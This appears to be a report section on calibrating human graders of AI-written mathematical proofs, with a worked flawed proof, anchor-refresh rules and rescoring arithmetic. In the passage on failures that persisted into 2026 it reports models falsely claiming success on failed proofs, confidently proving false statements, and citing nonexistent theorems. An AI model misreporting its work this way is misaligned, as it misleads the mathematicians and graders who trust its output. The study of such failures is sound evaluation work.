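An AI verdict is riskier than a list of possible problems because a grader can adopt it without checking anything. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often followed wrong suggestions in this way. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro matched the human experts more closely than other AI judges did in most fields, but it still passed 38% of the proofs the experts had failed.

AI assistance can also make an evaluation partly circular. Ma and colleagues used their experts' scores to test AI graders, but those experts had worked with an AI-generated marking scheme and could see an AI judgment. When OpenAI's o3 graded with the same marking schemes, its scores differed from the experts' by 0.96 points on average. With newly generated schemes, the difference rose to 1.16 to 1.20 points. The new schemes may have been worse, but the original ones had likely also shaped the experts' scores.

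A programme can reduce these risks by having graders record a score before they see any AI opinion, then explain any change they make afterwards. It can also test how summaries affect grading by randomly assigning graders to work with or without them. Some summaries should deliberately leave out the decisive error, to test whether graders look for errors the summary doesn't list.

### Building a set of model-output anchors

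The proofs should come from several capable models. ProofBench's team also tried two small models, but about 70% of those models' proofs scored 0, so they would provide few borderline cases. The problems should be hard enough that models solve only some of them. The Open Proof Corpus used contests on which models were expected to succeed about half the time, and 43% of its proofs were correct. Newer models may fail in different ways, so the set will need fresh examples.

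Anchors should include fluent correct proofs, fluent wrong proofs, unpolished correct proofs and unpolished wrong proofs in similar numbers, so that graders can't infer the score from style. From a set with only fluent wrong proofs and unpolished correct ones, graders would learn that fluent proofs are wrong.

Two experts should then score every proof separately, without AI assistance. If a single grader gets 5% of verdicts wrong, a set of 30 anchors has a 79% chance of containing at least one error. If two graders make independent errors and the programme keeps only the proofs on which they agree, the chance falls to about 8%. It would be higher if the graders tended to make the same mistakes, so they should also confirm each decisive error with a counterexample or a detailed calculation where possible. If they disagree about a proof, a third expert can decide, or the programme can use it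 for discussion practice instead of as an anchor.

Each anchor needs a note that identifies the decisive error and explains why the proof didn't get the next higher or lower score. Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that graders may learn little from the score alone.

The programme should hold back some of the scored proofs to test graders after training. The test proofs should cover problems not used in training, since a trainee who remembers a flaw from one proof could recognise it in another proof of the same problem. The test should also include sound proofs and some written by people.

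### A worked anchor

Here is an invented example of a fluent wrong proof. The problem is to prove that the product of any four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24.

> Among any four consecutive integers, exactly one is a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 4. The four integers also include an even number and a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6. It is well known that an integer divisible by two numbers is divisible by their product. Since 4 × 6 = 24, the result follows immediately.

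The statement is true and the first two sentences are correct, but the third is false. The number 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The rule holds only when the two divisors have no common factor, and 4 and 6 share a factor of 2.

On QEDBench's scale, a reasonable score is 0.5, and the note for graders might look like this:

| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | The claim that a number divisible by two numbers is divisible by their product |
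| Quick check | Try 12, which is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24 |
| Why not 0.75 | The error is not isolated, because the conclusion depends on it |
| Why not 0.25 | The earlier steps are correct and relevant |
| What might mislead a grader | The true conclusion, the confident wording and the phrase "well known" |

According to the note, the score depends on the proof as written, so the proof being easy to repair doesn't justify a 0.75, as some graders might argue. The proof should fail under the Open Proof Corpus's rules because it relies on a theorem that doesn't exist.

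A plainly written correct proof of the same statement makes a useful companion:

> Two of the numbers are even, and one of those is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides the product. One of the four numbers is a multiple of 3, so 3 also divides the product. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, 24 divides the product.

This proof earns a 1. Without the sentence about common factors, it would arguably earn 0.9, because it would lack an explanation but contain no false claims. The three versions show graders the difference between a missing reason and a wrong one.

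Trainees could still learn to distrust the phrase "well known" instead of checking the claim it describes. The held-back test should therefore include a sound proof that uses the phrase for a real theorem. Graders who react only to the wording will mark that proof wrong.

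## How quickly anchors drawn from AI models go out of date

School essays change slowly, so a testing programme can use the same human-work anchors for years, but model-output anchors come from systems that developers keep replacing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a regularly updated collection of mathematics tests, and names ten models that have held first place on its leaderboard. Three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, came out one a month from February to April 2026.

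Expert grading can't always keep up with new model releases. For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues used the latest versions of leading models when they started. By the time they published, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had replaced two of those models.

Anchors go out of date when AI work changes in its quality, its errors or what its style indicates, so that the anchors no longer prepare graders for the work they now see. The scores on old anchors remain correct when a new model takes the lead. A flawed proof that deserved 2 points out of 7 last year still deserves 2.

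### Quality changes fastest

In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), four experts graded 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried every problem four times. The seven weakest models produced 168 proofs, and only one earned full marks.

By contrast, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest, losing about three of the 168 points available across four attempts at each problem. An anchor set drawn from GPT-5.5 would contain almost no bad proofs, whereas one from early 2025 would have had almost no good ones.

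The two contests may differ in difficulty, but scores also rose on the 2025 problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports expert scores of up to 76% for systems from mid-2025. Those systems came out after the problems were public, so some may have been trained on solutions.

Weak proofs are still available from current models because models of the same generation vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored only 47% on the 2026 contest. But if all the low-scoring anchors come from one model, graders may learn to recognise its style instead of its errors.

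### What happened to errors between GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) compared errors across models with a scheme called Scarecrow. Crowdworkers took paid training and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on a test. They then marked problems in news paragraphs without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The study collected about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs. The machine text came from two sizes of GPT-2, from GPT-3, and from Grover, a model as large as the bigger GPT-2 but trained on news.

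| Type of error | Change across models |
|---|---|
| Wrong facts, violations of common sense, incoherence | Fell with larger models and with training on news |
| Bad arithmetic, poor grammar, straying from the prompt | Stopped improving before GPT-3 |
| Self-contradiction, repetition | More common in some larger models than in the smallest |

As models improve, they can start making new kinds of errors, such as self-contradiction. The smallest GPT-2 was so incoherent that it seldom made two claims clear enough to conflict. Similarly, a model has to write most of a proof before it can fail at a subtle special case, so graders of better models may need anchors for errors that earlier models never got far enough to make.

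The count of factual errors may have fallen because GPT-3's false claims were harder to recognise, not because there were fewer of them. Annotators marked a fact as wrong only if they knew it was wrong, and used a separate label for claims they would have to look up.

A model's output depends on its settings and the software it runs in, as well as its age. At one setting, GPT-3 produced more apparent errors than the larger version of GPT-2, but with an added penalty for repeating words, GPT-3 produced about as few as human writers did. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) found that on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points out of 42 in its provider's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, the software that the report promotes. A programme should therefore record the settings and software behind each anchor as well as the model's name.

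### Which proof failures lasted into 2026

Setting the faults that Petrov and colleagues catalogued in 2025 against later reports gives a mixed picture.

| Failure in the 2025 proofs | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Claiming to have solved a problem when the proof failed | Still common in most models that MathArena tested |
| Solving geometry problems with pages of algebra | Still common on the 2026 USAMO |
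| Critical calculation errors by DeepSeek-R1 | None in the version released in May 2025 |
| Citations to theorems that don't exist, mainly by Gemini 2.5 Pro | No comparable count for 2026 proofs |
| Putting a box around an answer when the problem asked for a proof | No comparable count for 2026 proofs |

The comparison is loose because the problems, models and graders all changed. If a failure has no later count, it may have disappeared or nobody may have looked for it. A better study would apply one error scheme to several generations of models, as Dou and colleagues did, but no known study does this for 2026 models.

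The best evidence that a flaw has persisted in newer models is for false claims of success. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues noted only two attempts in which a model admitted that it could not give a rigorous solution, both by OpenAI's o3. MathArena tests for false claims directly by altering statements from recent papers so that they are false, then telling a model to try to prove them. A model earns credit if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, GPT-5.4 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5%.

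These scores may understate how well the models would do in ordinary use, since the instruction implies that the statement is true. Even a persistent habit can weaken quickly. GPT-5.5, released about a month after GPT-5.4, scored nearly twice as high. An anchor showing a confident proof of a false statement would still be useful for most of these models, but it may not be for a programme that grades only the newest one.

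*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro failed on nearly all of a set of new research questions without indicating that they couldn't answer them. This observation is based on accounts by the mathematicians who posed the questions. The paper itself analyzes only eight proofs from a weaker model.

Models tend to use algebra to prove geometry problems, and these proofs are hard to grade. Of 44 attempts at the geometry problem in the 2025 contest, nine were correct, and all nine relied on algebra. In 2026 the calculations ran to pages, so MathArena's reviewers assumed that the AI judges had together found every relevant issue, and concentrated on grading those issues consistently. The reviewers could therefore have missed any error that all the AI judges missed. Anchors drawn from such proofs would be useful for as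 long as models write them, but experts would first have to verify the algebra independently.

AI checking is also changing which errors reach human graders. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that submitted six proofs to the official graders of the 2026 IMO after its own panel of AI checkers had passed all six. The graders gave four proofs full marks and the other two one point each. A separate jury of AI models had also credited those two. Two proofs are too few to show a trend, but if software removes the proofs with obvious errors, anchors with obvious errors will be poor practice for grading the rest.

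### When the same style comes to mean something else

OpenAI's models wrote some of the clearest proofs in both years. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues praised how o3-mini and o1-pro presented their proofs, though the models scored only 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42. In 2026, MathArena's human judges found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, and GPT-5.4 scored 95%.

Graders who had studied the 2025 proofs could reasonably have concluded that clear writing was no evidence of a sound argument. A year later, of the models those judges reviewed, the one that wrote most clearly was also the most accurate. In the lens model's terms, the validity of clear writing as a cue had changed, though the cue itself stayed much the same. An anchor set can therefore become misleading even if the models' style doesn't change.

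This comparison covers only a few models, and it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4's clearer proofs are more often correct than its less clear ones. Graders who work on one model's output would need that relationship checked separately for that model's proofs.

### Rescoring old responses

Old anchors can still help show whether new graders are stricter or more lenient than the previous ones. Two teams graded o3 on the 2025 USAMO problems. Petrov and colleagues' graders gave it 22% of the points, while Luong and colleagues report 52%. The second figure probably comes from one attempt per problem, since every percentage they give for this contest corresponds to a whole number of points. The gap could come from luck, different settings or different grading standards. Neither team reports grading the other's responses, so nobody can separate these explanations.

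Educational testing programmes have a standard way to check whether a new panel scores differently from an earlier one. They mix a sample of old responses with the new ones, and the new panel scores them all without knowing which are old. Because the old responses haven't changed, any change in their average score beyond random error must come from the panel.

Suppose a 2025 panel gave a set of old AI responses an average of 4.2 on a six-point scale, and the 2026 panel gives the same responses 3.9. The new panel is 0.3 points stricter. If it gives new outputs an average of 4.4, their score on the 2025 scale is

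4.4 + (4.2 − 3.9) = 4.7

Without the correction, the new outputs would seem only 0.2 points better than the old ones. With it, they are 0.5 points better.

The correction has its own margin of error. If the difference between the two panels' scores for a response has a standard deviation of 0.6, the shift estimated from 30 rescored responses has a standard error of 0.6/√30, or about 0.11. The corrected score is 4.7 give or take about 0.2, not counting error in the score of the new outputs. Rescoring 120 responses would halve that margin.

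The programme can't use its training anchors for this, because graders already know their scores. It needs a set of old responses that it never shows in calibration sessions. The grading rules must also stay the same. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, a proof earns nothing if any essential step is unproved, whereas Petrov and colleagues gave partial credit. A panel that switched from partial credit to the all-or-nothing rule would appear to have become much stricter.

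### When the correction fails

The calculation assumes that the panel's strictness has changed equally for old and new outputs. If it hasn't, the same published scores can mean quite different things.

| Change in strictness on old outputs | Change on new outputs | New outputs on the 2025 scale | Improvement over old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 stricter | 0.3 stricter | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 stricter | No change | 4.4 | 0.2 |
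| 0.3 stricter | 0.6 stricter | 5.0 | 0.8 |

There are good reasons to expect the 2026 graders to be stricter on old outputs than on new ones, which would make the correction overstate progress. They may have studied the typical faults of 2025 models and become better at finding those faults, but no better at finding new ones. They may also recognise an old response by its boxed answer or muddled layout and mark it down.

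Hiding dated formatting might make it harder for graders to recognise older responses. MathArena had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each proof in a standard format before AI judges graded it, and its researchers checked that the model followed the instructions. A programme could do the same to old and new responses before human graders see them. Rewriting could repair or introduce an error, so someone would have to compare each rewrite with the original.

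One could test the assumption directly by training a fresh group of graders on the 2025 materials alone and having them score some of the new outputs. If their average is close to 4.7, the correction is probably sound. No known proof-grading project has tried this.

The 2025 panel may also have been too lenient because it missed errors that the 2026 panel found. If so, converting new scores to the 2025 scale would reintroduce that leniency, and it makes more sense to put the old responses on the 2026 scale and compare 3.9 with 4.4. The difference is still 0.5, but the scores reflect the quality of the work more accurately.

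### A proposed rule for refreshing anchors

Programmes could split their anchors into a stable core and a replaceable part. Rescoring is established practice in student testing, but no known project has tested the rule below on AI work.

The core should contain work whose score doesn't depend on the habits of one model. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) created such work by taking correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and inserting subtle errors designed to lose particular numbers of points. It did this to test AI graders, but the method would also suit human graders. However, a planted error may not resemble the errors AI systems make themselves, so the core should also include a few AI proofs with long-lasting faults, such as a confidently worded argument for a false statement.

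The replaceable part of the anchor set should come from the systems that graders are about to assess, run with the same software and settings. The programme would build it the same way as a first set of model-output anchors and replace perhaps a third of it at a time, so that successive sets overlap.

| Trigger | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Graders disagree more about new outputs but not about planted core responses | The anchors don't cover current work | Discuss the disputed outputs and turn some into anchors |
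| Graders disagree more about both | Their standards have drifted | Hold another calibration session with the existing anchors |
| Graders report an error that no anchor shows | Models have begun to make it, or graders have begun to notice it | Have two experts confirm the error, then add an example |
| Most new outputs score above or below the anchors | Quality has moved | Add anchors at the missing levels |
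| A developer changes the model or its software | Any of the above may follow | Score a small sample before grading resumes |

The programme needs a threshold for disagreement, or it will react to chance variation. Suppose two graders normally disagree on about 10% of verdicts and the programme double-scores 100 proofs a week. Chance alone would produce 17 or more disagreements in about 2% of weeks, so a threshold of 17 would cause roughly one false alarm a year.

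Disagreement between graders won't reveal an error that they all miss, and it may fall as models improve, because graders easily agree on correct proofs. The programme should therefore also plant thoroughly checked outputs from current models, and refresh the anchors if graders start to miss errors in those outputs.

### Comparability or relevance

A developer tracking progress over several years needs scores with a consistent meaning, which favours a large core. But a mathematician deciding whether to trust a proof from this month's model gains little from that consistency and would benefit more from recent anchors.

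The choice also affects how errors build up. A programme could link each year's panel to the previous one with a new set of shared responses. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.11, the standard error after four links is 0.11 × √4, or 0.22. Linking every panel directly to the same held-back core responses would avoid this. But as those responses age, a change in graders' strictness becomes less likely to apply equally to them and to new work. A programme that used both methods could treat disagreement between them as a warning.

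MathArena already handles a similar problem for AI benchmarks. It retires tests that have become too easy, issues new versions of some tests every month, and uses a statistical model to compare systems that took different tests. The probability that a system answers a question correctly depends on the system's ability θ, the question's difficulty d and how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, α:

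probability = σ(α(θ − d))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Systems that took both old and new tests link the two. But the statistical model has no term for a grader's severity, so a programme that relies on human judgment would still have to rescore old responses.

Refreshing part of a set need not take long. At the pace of QEDBench's experts, scoring 40 candidates to find 20 good anchors would take about 30 hours, plus the time to write notes on each one.
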